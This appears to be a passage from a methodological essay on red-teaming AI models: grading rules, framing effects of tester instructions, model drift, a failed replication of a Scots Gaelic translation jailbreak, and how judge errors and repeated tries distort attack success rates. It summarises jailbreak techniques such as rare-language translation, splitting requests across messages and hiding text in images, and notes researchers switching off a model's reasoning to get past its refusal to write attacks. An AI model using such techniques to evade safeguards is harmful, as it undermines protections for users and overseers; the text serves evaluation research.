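Protocols can give more guidance on judging a model's responses than on eliciting them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, settles its rules before testing starts. Such rules are necessary for cyber misuse because the topic of a request is a poor guide to its harm. For example, a program that finds the open entry points to a network is equally useful to its defenders and to an intruder.

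Scale writes two documents in advance. One lists what it will test, organized by eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The other contains instructions for graders on how to score a conversation. Graders first read the request alone and rate what the user was asking for. Then they read the reply and rate how much closer it brought the user to causing harm. Oathout and colleagues chose this order because the same request looks innocent after a harmless reply and malicious after a dangerous one. The refund tester wrote down forecasts before each message for much the same reason.

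Graders rate the reply by what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while one given working code needs only a target. The two ratings together determine how serious the finding is. For example, handing over a working scanner is a medium finding when the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one when the user had named a target. Graders judge the whole conversation, since an attacker can ask for a tool in harmless-looking pieces, and they disregard cover stories. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

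Anthropic's rubric rewarded the amount of relevant information in an answer, and participants exploited that with long, rambling answers. Scale's rule is based on what the user still lacks, which should be harder to exploit because extra background doesn't bring anyone closer to a working tool. It probably also measures harm better. A language model can apply Anthropic's rubric to thousands of answers at little cost, but applying Scale's rule takes more skill because the grader has to know what a working tool requires. Scale uses security experts to judge what a model has built.

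In September 2026 Scale ran a simpler test on six models, using 1,849 human-written prompts. A language model marked a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so the rule about judging whole conversations did not apply, and the results don't show how the models would respond to an attacker who splits a job across messages.

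Oathout and colleagues have a commercial reason to present red teaming as work that needs careful preparation by specialists, but their advice is easy to test. Two graders could separately score the same hundred conversations with and without the written rules, and the team could count how often they chose the same severity in each case.

The shop could do a smaller version of this in an afternoon. Before anyone attacks the assistant, two employees separately mark twenty made-up replies, including hints and wrong figures, as leaks or not. Wherever they disagree, the rule needs another sentence to cover that case. Settling this before the test is better because neither employee yet knows which answer would make the tester look good.

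### Do protocols turn into checklists?

The military writers Singh and colleagues drew on feared that standard procedures would dull a red team, and the AI protocols give some grounds for that fear. OWASP appears to want both standardization and flexibility. Its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative promises "a standardized methodology", but when OWASP announced the 2025 guide, it encouraged readers to adapt the checklists because "every environment is different".

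A list of techniques contains only known attacks, and developers read the same lists. Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on attacks a language model had generated from descriptions of known jailbreaks. In the bounty, well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without such classifiers did not appear in the successful reports. A tester who tried only those jailbreaks would have concluded that the system was secure. Participants who were free to try anything found a programming error and a weakness in the marking scheme, which nobody would have thought to list.

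Counting vulnerabilities can make this worse. OWASP suggests measuring an exercise partly by how many the team finds. A team that wants a high count will do better with ten variations on an easy fault than with a week spent on a difficult one. OWASP also asks for severity, which should limit the temptation to pursue easy faults.

However, testers without a list don't necessarily search more widely. Some testers in Feffer and colleagues' review kept returning to the easiest harm, and most of the self-rated experts who attacked GPT-3.5 copied existing jailbreaks. An item on a list can prompt testers to try something they would otherwise have skipped out of habit.

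OWASP's guide describes a red team that asked a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot about the legal alcohol limit in both Japanese and English. When asked in English, the chatbot answered with the law of English-speaking countries, which could get a driver in Japan into serious trouble. A mediocre tester whose checklist included "ask the same thing in another language" would have quickly found this error, which even a brilliant tester working only in Japanese would have missed.

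A team can standardise some parts of a protocol and leave others open, which the objection also overlooks. Anthropic fixed the questions, the judge and the payment but not the methods, and its participants tried methods ranging from role play to hiding text in images. Fixing the goals had a drawback, because participants had no financial reason to look for dangerous answers outside the ten questions, or to improve an answer once it had half the detail of one from an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues concede that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

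There is a strong case for fixing the threat model, the judge's rule, the number of repeats and the records, because without them nobody can tell whether two teams disagree about the system or just tested it differently. The case for fixing the techniques is much weaker. A list of techniques works best as a minimum, with time set aside for testers to try their own ideas. It also helps to report high-risk scenarios that the team decided not to run, as the Japanese institute advises, because this shows readers what the testing left out.

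Nobody seems to have established how much time a team should spend off the list. A team could find out for itself by adding a column to the session log that records whether testers found each fault by following the list or by departing from it. If they keep finding the serious faults by departing from it, the team should spend less time on the list and add the new discoveries to it.

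## Why repeated exercises give different results

Suppose the shop hires two outside teams to test its assistant, a month apart. The first team gets the assistant to reveal its refund limit in a third of their conversations, and the second never does. The shop's latest fix may explain the difference, but the second team may also have been weaker, worked from different instructions, applied a different rule for what counts as a leak, or tested a different version of the underlying model. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but not all.

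### The instructions

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on instructions. It compares 228 earlier exercises and methods along thirteen dimensions. People did the attacking in 38 of them, and software did in the other 190. Five of the dimensions describe the instructions: how narrowly they name the risk, how long they are, whether they give examples, whether they define harm, and what they allow or forbid. The other eight describe the surrounding exercise, such as the testers' expertise, time limit and pay.

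The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some told testers only to make the AI "behave badly", while others named one risk area and divided it into subcategories. Instructions for people often set limits, such as a ban on destructive actions, whereas instructions for software often told the attacking model that no ethical or legal limits applied to it.

To find out whether this variation matters, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set for each of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at each of three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For example, the least detailed version for physical harm named only that kind of harm,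 the next named loss of life, and the most detailed also named a particular poison.

The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then read each set and wrote 100 attacks. PAIR, a published program, refined the attacks against each of five models with publicly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which made 22,500 attacks in all. PAIR and the judge, another language model, also stayed the same throughout. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse.

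| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% at the lowest level, 16.1% at the middle, 17.3% at the highest |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, but detail had opposite effects for different types of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail lowered success for harm to autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%) and physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%), but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions did best, at 22.7%. So the results don't establish how specific instructions should be in general.

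Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm specified in the instructions multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target multiplies them by 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. But this comparison depends on which targets they chose. When they added one of the most capable proprietary models, the variation between targets grew so much that the multiplier for a change of target rose to about 5.7. The choice of model is therefore likely to matter far more than the instructions when comparing a well-defended model with a poorly defended one.

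The name "framing effect" is also slightly misleading. In psychology, it means that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Here, instructions about a poison and instructions about physical harm in general set different goals, and one may be harder to achieve. Differences in length, examples and definitions are closer to differences in wording alone, but the evidence on them is weaker because the researchers did not vary them separately. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. With so few originals, something else about the ones with examples could explain why they did better, as the paper acknowledges. The thousands of attacks also came from just 45 texts, and the statistical model does not account for differences between individual texts, so the effects of length and detail are probably less certain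 than the reported significance suggests.

The replication on the frontier model gave mixed support to the main experiment's findings. When the frontier model was the target, a smaller share of attacks succeeded. Across the 4,153 valid attempts against it, instruction length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no significant effect (p = 0.328). Definitions of harm still had a clear effect, while detail and examples were only just significant (p = 0.047 and 0.049). When the frontier model instead rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks, success rates rose and the general pattern returned. But examples and definitions were significant only after the researchers removed the part of the statistical model that allowed for other differences between the five original texts.

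All the attackers were models, so any effect on people is an inference. It is plausible because studies of online piecework have found that clearer instructions and examples change what workers produce. But some of the results may be specific to models. GLM-4.7-Flash has had safety training, and it refused to write attacks until the researchers switched off its reasoning. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals, but a paid human tester would be very unlikely to refuse for that reason. The small model also seems to have misread some instructions, because the opening attacks it wrote from one text included a plain request to explain climate change.

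Feffer and colleagues are right that readers need both sets of instructions to compare two exercises. In this experiment, medium-length instructions did about four points worse than long ones, and instructions without examples did about seven points worse than those with them. Without seeing the instructions, readers could mistake gaps of that size for a difference between models. But calling any success rate published without its instructions "uninterpretable", as Feffer and colleagues do, is too strong, because a model that fails in 90% of attempts has a problem whatever the testers were told.

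### The testers

No published study seems to have given two comparable teams the same instructions and the same target to measure how much the result depends on the people. Differences in skill matter more when a team is small. Suppose one in ten available testers could get the assistant to reveal the refund limit. A team of five picked at random would include at least one of them about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Two such teams would nearly half the time disagree about whether the assistant leaks the limit, even with identical instructions and an unchanged target.

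A team's background probably affects which faults it finds as well as how many. Majumdar and colleagues note that most employees who red-team have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing covers only English. A team of engineers might extract the refund limit in minutes but never notice that the assistant misstates customers' legal rights. A team of consumer lawyers might notice the misstatement but fail to extract the limit, and neither team would have made a mistake.

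Readers often cannot check for this. In the appendix to their study, Feffer and colleagues classify only 19 of the 38 manual exercises by number of testers and only nine by duration, presumably because the reports of the others gave no usable figure.

An organisation with twenty testers could measure how much results depend on the tester and how much on the instructions. It would prepare two sets of instructions and two similar AI assistants, and have every tester work once with each set, in random order. If results differ more between people using the same instructions than between the two sets, the organisation should put more effort into hiring and training testers than into redrafting instructions. The experiment would take a few days and fill the largest gap in the evidence.

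### Targets that change without notice

The target model may also have changed, even if its name hasn't. Most people use a large model through an API, a connection to a copy that runs on a provider's computers. The provider may retrain the model, compress it to save money, or edit its hidden instructions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists these and several other kinds of change, which outside users have to detect without direct access to the model.

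*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a model served through an API. Some providers report the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each fragment of a reply. The researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of each reply. A lasting shift in the averages means that something has changed. In trials on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

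They then checked 189 connections at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, on 29 of the connections (about 15%). All but three of the changes affected models whose weights anybody can download, which might have seemed the most dependable. The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new processors, and many of the changes may not have affected safety. It also works only where a provider reports the probabilities, which fewer than a quarter of the connections on one large marketplace did. Still, a team that repeats a test after six months cannot assume that it is facing the same target.

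Some changes are large. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI's GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. In one case, the typical error shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day, which the researchers traced to a November 2024 update. Hidden instructions can change just as suddenly. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X. Grok's owner blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

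An unchanged model may give different responses to the same prompt. Testers can usually turn off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words by setting the *temperature* to zero. But the calculations still vary slightly because providers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different machines. A team can therefore expect a similar success rate over many attempts, but not identical responses.

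A team can keep a fixed copy of a model with downloadable weights, along with the software that runs it. Only the developer can do this with a proprietary model, and developers eventually retire old versions. Once a version is retired, nobody can find out how often an attack worked on it or whether a different wording would have worked better.

Saved replies remain useful even then. A second team can check whether they contain what the report claims, have a new judge score them, and compare the two judges' scores reply by reply. If the first team also saved the model's answers to a few harmless questions, asked many times, the second can put the same questions to the current version. A clear change in the answers would be a good reason to blame a change in the model before blaming either team. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, since a developer might have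 changed only how it handles dangerous requests.

### A jailbreak in Scots Gaelic

A well-known failed replication from 2023 and 2024 depended on this kind of evidence. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported that an attacker could get past the model's safety training by using a translation service to put a forbidden request into a language with little written material online, then translating the answer back. They tried 520 harmful requests in each of twelve languages. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English, compared with 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could pick whichever of four rare languages worked best for each request would have succeeded with 79% of them.

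The paper was well documented by the standards of the field. It named the exact version of GPT-4, the translation service and the temperature (zero), and it set out the rule human judges applied. It also gave an example in which GPT-4 appeared to start explaining how to make a bomb, though the printed answer broke off during the first step.

Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) recall in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* that their group at the University of California, Berkeley, was excited by the result and tried to reproduce it. As described in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), they sent the same request, translated by the same service, to the same version of GPT-4 at the same temperature of zero. The paper prints three answers in full, which differ from one another despite the zero temperature. Each began much like the original, then turned into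 advice to plan the project, gather materials, put the pieces together and test the result. None contained anything useful about explosives, and an older version of GPT-4 gave similar answers.

The replication did not support the claim that GPT-4 had given attackers "actionable items", but it did reproduce the model's behaviour, at least for this request. Yong and colleagues had counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic, and the three new answers would probably pass that test too. A reader of the original paper could not have spotted the gap between the behaviour and the claim, because the part of the answer that would have revealed it was missing.

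Souly and colleagues found the answers to several other published jailbreaks similarly empty. They suspected that disguising a request makes a model worse at answering it, and tested this on a model with its safety training removed. Since that model would answer anything, a jailbreak could only affect the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make the answers worse. However, they printed full answers for only one of the 520 Gaelic requests, so their paper shows that the example was misleading but doesn't give a corrected figure for the 43%.

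Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a later test of the same family of attack, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated 50 requests into four rare languages and sent them to three small models with public weights. In 144 of the 150 combinations of request and model, at least one reply contained no stock refusal phrase, but a stricter judge accepted only four. When the researchers read 50 replies from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. They were not trying to reproduce the original scores, and small models may handle Gaelic much worse than GPT-4 did. But they could explain their own result because they could read the replies.

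The paper by Nguyen and colleagues also shows how easily records go missing. It draws on an earlier thesis which, they admit, does not fully specify which replies each judge received. If a study about measurement can lose such details, the tester's page of notes probably leaves out important ones too.

### Missing code

The largest recent attempt to re-run published attacks had better results. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one AI model reads a paper and plans a program to carry out its attack, a second writes the program, and a third checks it against the plan. They used the system to rebuild 30 attacks and ran each, as far as possible, with the same model, requests and settings as the original paper.

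The new success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones because overshoots and shortfalls cancelled out. The typical gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. For six of the 30 attacks, the gap exceeded ten points, and the new rates ranged from 16 points below the published ones to 20 above. Chance could account for many of the smaller gaps. If an attack succeeds with 80% of requests, two runs of 50 independent requests each will differ by about six points on average.

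The procedure also partly explains the near-zero average. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published figure, another AI agent looked for the cause and tried to repair the program. It did not do this for attacks that exceeded the published figure. Judging by the reported improvement in six attacks, these repairs raised the overall average by about two points. Fixing bugs is reasonable, but the system had the published figure as a target, so this test is less independent than one where the second team works without seeing the original result.

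For 22 of the attacks, the system could consult the original researchers' code, and its versions averaged about two points above the published success rates. The eight it rebuilt from the paper alone fell about four and a half points short. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, and one attack gained 48.6 points. They chose these five partly because the rebuilt versions had beaten the published figures, so the usual benefit of having the code is probably smaller.

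The code mostly supplied small choices that the papers had left out, such as how often to retry after a refusal, how to lay out a message, what format to demand for the answer, and how long a reply to allow. It rarely contained a new idea. Without the code, attacks that were little more than a template lost only about five points, while complicated ones with many unstated defaults lost far more. Articles about the TEA laser had left out the same kind of details. Code includes these details even when nobody has noticed that they matter.

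### The minimum record

Each of these failures suggests something that a team should save for whoever repeats its work.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The full instructions to the testers | Their wording and examples may affect how many attacks succeed |
| The number of testers, their backgrounds and languages, and their hours | Two small teams can disagree just because of who was on them |
| The target's exact version, the date, the settings, the hidden instructions and any filters | Providers change models without notice |
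| The target's answers to a few harmless questions, asked many times | A later team can use them to check whether the target has changed |
| The attack code with all its defaults or, for manual work, every message | Attacks that researchers rebuilt from papers alone tended to fall short |
| Every reply in full, including refusals | A shortened example can make an empty answer look dangerous |
| The judge's rule, and which replies the judge saw | Replies can stay on topic without being of any use |

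Most of this takes little effort if the testing software saves it automatically. If some of it is unsafe to publish, the team can give it to the developer and publish a description instead. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing confidential instructions along their thirteen dimensions. They have temporarily withheld the name of the frontier model they used, so nobody else can yet repeat that part of their study.

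With this record, the tester's colleague could check the refund finding and would know how many conversations to try before giving up. The colleague would still need the tester's log or an interview to learn why the tester went back to the subject of ordinary refunds after fourteen minutes.

A tester who only wants to show that a fault exists does not need all of this documentation. If the assistant reveals the real limit once, the shop knows that the limit can leak and can move it somewhere safer without knowing how many hours the tester worked. A small firm with one chatbot should not delay a fix to complete its paperwork. But even a claim that a fault exists needs the whole reply, the version of the target, and some check that the content is correct. The Gaelic bomb instructions seemed to show a fault until the full answers were read.

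The short record is also not enough for the shop to check whether its fix worked. If the attack originally succeeded in one conversation out of five, ten new attempts would all fail about 11% of the time even without a fix. Someone who saved only the successful conversation cannot work out the original success rate, and so cannot say how many failures would be convincing evidence that the fix worked.

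When a team tries to show that a fault exists and finds nothing, its report becomes evidence that the system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on who looked, for how long, with what instructions and at which version of the system. Nobody knows in advance which exercises will find nothing, so it makes sense to save the full record every time and decide afterwards how much of it to report.

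## What an attack success rate measures and when two can be compared

The shop may replace its assistant, and two suppliers have sent it red-team reports. One reports an attack success rate of 20%, the other 45%. Even if both suppliers kept every record, the shop can't yet tell which assistant is safer, because the two percentages may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often have this problem. They all work at Microsoft, which has AI products of its own to defend, but most of their case is arithmetic that anyone can check.

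They compare the problem to a medical trial. It would be unfair to compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one, and enrolling more patients would not fix that. In red teaming, such mismatches are common and harder to spot because everyone calls the result an attack success rate.

### What the rate is an estimate of

A success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues say that a team has to define three things before anyone can know which probability it is estimating:

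- The *success criterion* states exactly which replies count as undesirable behaviour. For the shop, it might be any reply that states the true refund limit.
- The *distribution of goals* describes the range of things attackers might want and how often each comes up. The shop might care about the refund limit, a staff discount code and other customers' addresses, and not equally.
- The *conditions of attack* cover the attacker's access, resources and information, including how many tries they get. When people do the attacking, the conditions also include their instructions, which can shift the rate by several percentage points.

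The underlying probability, α, is the chance that an attacker under these conditions achieves a goal drawn from this distribution, according to this criterion. Nobody can observe α directly, so a test uses a list of requests in place of the distribution of goals and a judge in place of the criterion.

Two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they meet two requirements. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is *measurement validity*, which means each rate accurately measures its own probability. A precise definition doesn't guarantee either. A team could define undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

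Running the same test twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer has trained a new model on the test questions, repeating the test will make that model look safer than it is. Sometimes a fair comparison also requires changing the procedure. To compare toxic replies in English and French, a team needs one definition of toxicity but different test messages.

### Three rates from twelve conversations

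An attack success rate usually counts goals rather than attacks, so a team can raise its rate by changing how it counts.

Suppose a tester has four goals: to get the refund limit, a discount code, a supplier's name and a manager's phone number. The tester tries three methods once on each goal, which makes twelve conversations. Method A gets the limit and the code, method B gets the supplier's name, and method C gets only the limit. Four of the twelve conversations succeed, or 33%. Method A, the best single method, achieves two of the four goals, or 50%. At least one method works for three of the four goals, or 75%.

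All three figures are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known paper uses "Top-1" for the kind of figure that is 50% here, and another uses it for the kind that is 75%. The 50% is also likely to overstate how well method A works in general, because the tester picked A as the best after seeing the results. To measure that, the tester would have to try A on new goals.

### One try against 392

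The number of tries matters even more. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This grows quickly:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
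| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. They reported that their new attack method succeeded at a rate of 0.89 against a version of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had made public, compared with 0.31 for an established method. They concluded that their method was more effective. But it collected 392 replies to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the established method collected only one per request. If every request had a 0.56% chance of success on each try, 392 tries would be enough to produce a rate of 0.89.

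The true chance per try was higher than that. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the new method, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at most settings. The established method's rate was 31%, so the ranking might well have reversed if both had been given one try. But the 20% comes from a later run, and nobody has published the fairest comparison, which would also give the established method 392 tries. The original figures therefore don't show which method is better.

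The rerun corrected a second conclusion. Huang and colleagues had reported that some randomness settings made the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each request at each setting. They found that the single-try success rate barely changed except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose a great deal.

Two extreme cases show how both can be true. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the single-try rate is also 20%, but almost all requests succeed at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved the model some way from the first case towards the second by giving many requests that would never have succeeded a small chance of success.

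So a sophisticated attack that gets many tries has to do better than simply repeating the plain request, and it may not. In 2024 Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 tries per request but sent the plain requests, without a jailbreak, only once. On another version of Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model. The rerun used a different judge, so by Chouldechova and colleagues' own standards 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, though they expect the two judges to agree on most replies.

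These models are long out of date, and a current one may refuse most such requests nearly every time, but the arithmetic still applies. If each try has a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding, 392 tries give a success rate of about 4%. A team that reported this next to a rival's single-try rate of zero would be making the same mistake.

How many tries a test should allow depends on the threat model. Suppose an attack on the shop's assistant works one time in twenty. A customer might manage thirty conversations in an evening, which gives a 79% chance of at least one leak. If the shop locks an account after three suspicious conversations, the chance falls to 14%. Either figure could be the right one to report, as long as both suppliers allow the same number of tries. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. If thirty conversations produce the answers £80, £100 and £50, and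 one of them is the real limit, the judge counts a success, but the customer still doesn't know which answer is right.

### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

Two rates can meet the first requirement but not the second because the list of requests is bad. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. The requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, when sent once with no jailbreak. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%.

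Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, so a model that answered them was not necessarily unsafe. In the adult category, one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

They then checked all ten requests in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3, a later Meta model, responded to three of the requests by simply asking for more information, and refused the one clear violation.

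Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as striking because OpenAI prohibited political activities. With so few clear violations on the list, the figure is weak evidence of whether the models would break the policy. The review is one group's reading of a loosely worded document, and a stricter reader might count several of the borderline cases as violations. But if seven out of ten requests are debatable, the rate depends mostly on how the judge classifies them.

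Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories. If a model complies with 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about crime, the crime requests may just have been more blatant. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would be sound if both sets of requests were samples of what real users ask, because it would show which kind of misbehaviour happens more often in practice.

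### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Even with a good list, the judge will make mistakes. Let α be the true share of replies that meet the success criterion, with one reply per goal. The *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The judge's successes come from two places: the real ones it recognises, which make up TPR × α of all replies, and the failures it lets through, which make up FPR × (1 − α). Therefore

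expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The following error rates reproduce their result, with 100 replies per system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.76 and 0.16 |
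| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge recognises | 45 | 38 |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 15 | 8 |
| Reported success rate | 60% | 46% |

The judge overcounts successful attacks on A and slightly undercounts them on B, so a buyer would wrongly choose B as the safer system. More conversations would not help, because 10,000 replies from each system would make the margins of error very narrow but leave both success rates wrong.

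False positives matter most for well-defended systems. If only 1% of attacks work, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 will report a success rate of about 6%, and about five in six of the reported successes will be mistakes. Repeated tries make this much worse. If every attack on a model fails, but the judge wrongly passes one failure in a hundred and its mistakes are independent, there is a 98% chance that the judge will mark at least one of 392 replies as a success.

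This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals for compliance, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a simple rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the order reversed, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Some attack methods can cause the same problem by confusing the target into producing nonsense that looks harmful to a judge.

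If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Rearranging the formula gives

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For system A this is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, and for system B it is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60. Both equal the true rate of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction for language models used as judges. It estimates the error rates from a sample labelled by people and includes a way to calculate the margin of error.

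Reusing one system's error rates for the next saves expensive labelling, but it can make the estimate less accurate than no correction at all. If the team applied A's error rates to B, it would get (0.46 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 27%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 46%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a failure in real data. It compares two models' answers to exam-style questions, and in biology, using the same correction for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate one was more accurate. The questions tested knowledge, not safety, but the formula is the same.

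Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model. When this difference is small, the correction divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every error in the estimates. With one of the judges in the biology test, the difference was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A gap this large is a reason not to use the same correction for both models. Fiedler acknowledges that a shared correction can go wrong even when the two values are equal. This happens in the example above, where the difference is 0.60 for both systems.

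### How reliable are automated judges?

Developers of automated judges usually report that the judges agree closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether that agreement holds when someone is attacking the model. The study ran several attacks on four models with public weights, using 100 harmful requests, then collected 6,642 human labels on the replies and compared them with the verdicts of four published judges.

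On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Their accuracy also depended on the target. When the requests were sent without any disguise, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's. Under the formula, error rates that vary between targets can distort a comparison of their attack success rates.

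The judges' accuracy on all replies would be much higher than the headline result suggests. To save effort, people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are most of what a model under attack produces and which any competent judge gets right.

But flagged replies are the ones that make up a success rate, and people agreed that only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. Their standard was lenient, since they counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. The proportion would probably be higher in an ordinary test, because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave it many chances to produce a false alarm. In one comparison, that attack went from the highest success rate to the lowest when the researchers scaled the rates down to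 allow for false alarms. The adjustment could only lower the rates, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as safe, and any real successes among them stayed uncounted.

Adding judges helped less than one might hope, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. The researchers got better results by requiring several flagged replies before counting a request as achieved. They also kept only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This improves the measurement but changes what it measures, because the shorter list no longer represents the original range of goals. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be hard to judge but still worth testing for.

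Choosing a judge usually means choosing which mistakes to accept. *MultiBreak* (2026), which presents a collection of test conversations, compares two automated judges with human judges. Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this task, agreed with people more often overall than a GPT model did, but it marked many harmless answers as unsafe, far more than the GPT model.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on conversations in which a model might have written malicious code. A large general-purpose model flagged 99% of the real cases, but only 63% of its flags were correct. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on labelled examples flagged 75% of the real cases, and 88% of its flags were correct. About 59% of the labelled conversations were real successes. On a set like that, the first judge would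 give a success rate of about 93%, and the second about 50%.

Horal and colleagues used the second judge because the verdicts determined their attack software's next move, and false alarms would have misdirected the software.

### A tournament with two kinds of score

The team built that software for a 2025 contest run by Amazon, in which five university teams attacked AI coding assistants that five other teams had built. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. An automatic tool first searched the assistant's code for security weaknesses, and the attacker won the conversation if the tool found a serious enough one. Otherwise, three security experts read the conversation and decided by majority whether the assistant had helped with malicious activity.

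Horal and colleagues reported the second tournament's results separately for the tool and the experts. They had 200 conversations with each assistant. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Assistant | Successes found by the tool | Successes found by experts | Experts' successes as a share of the conversations they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 11% |
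| 3 | 42.5% | 5.0% | 9% |
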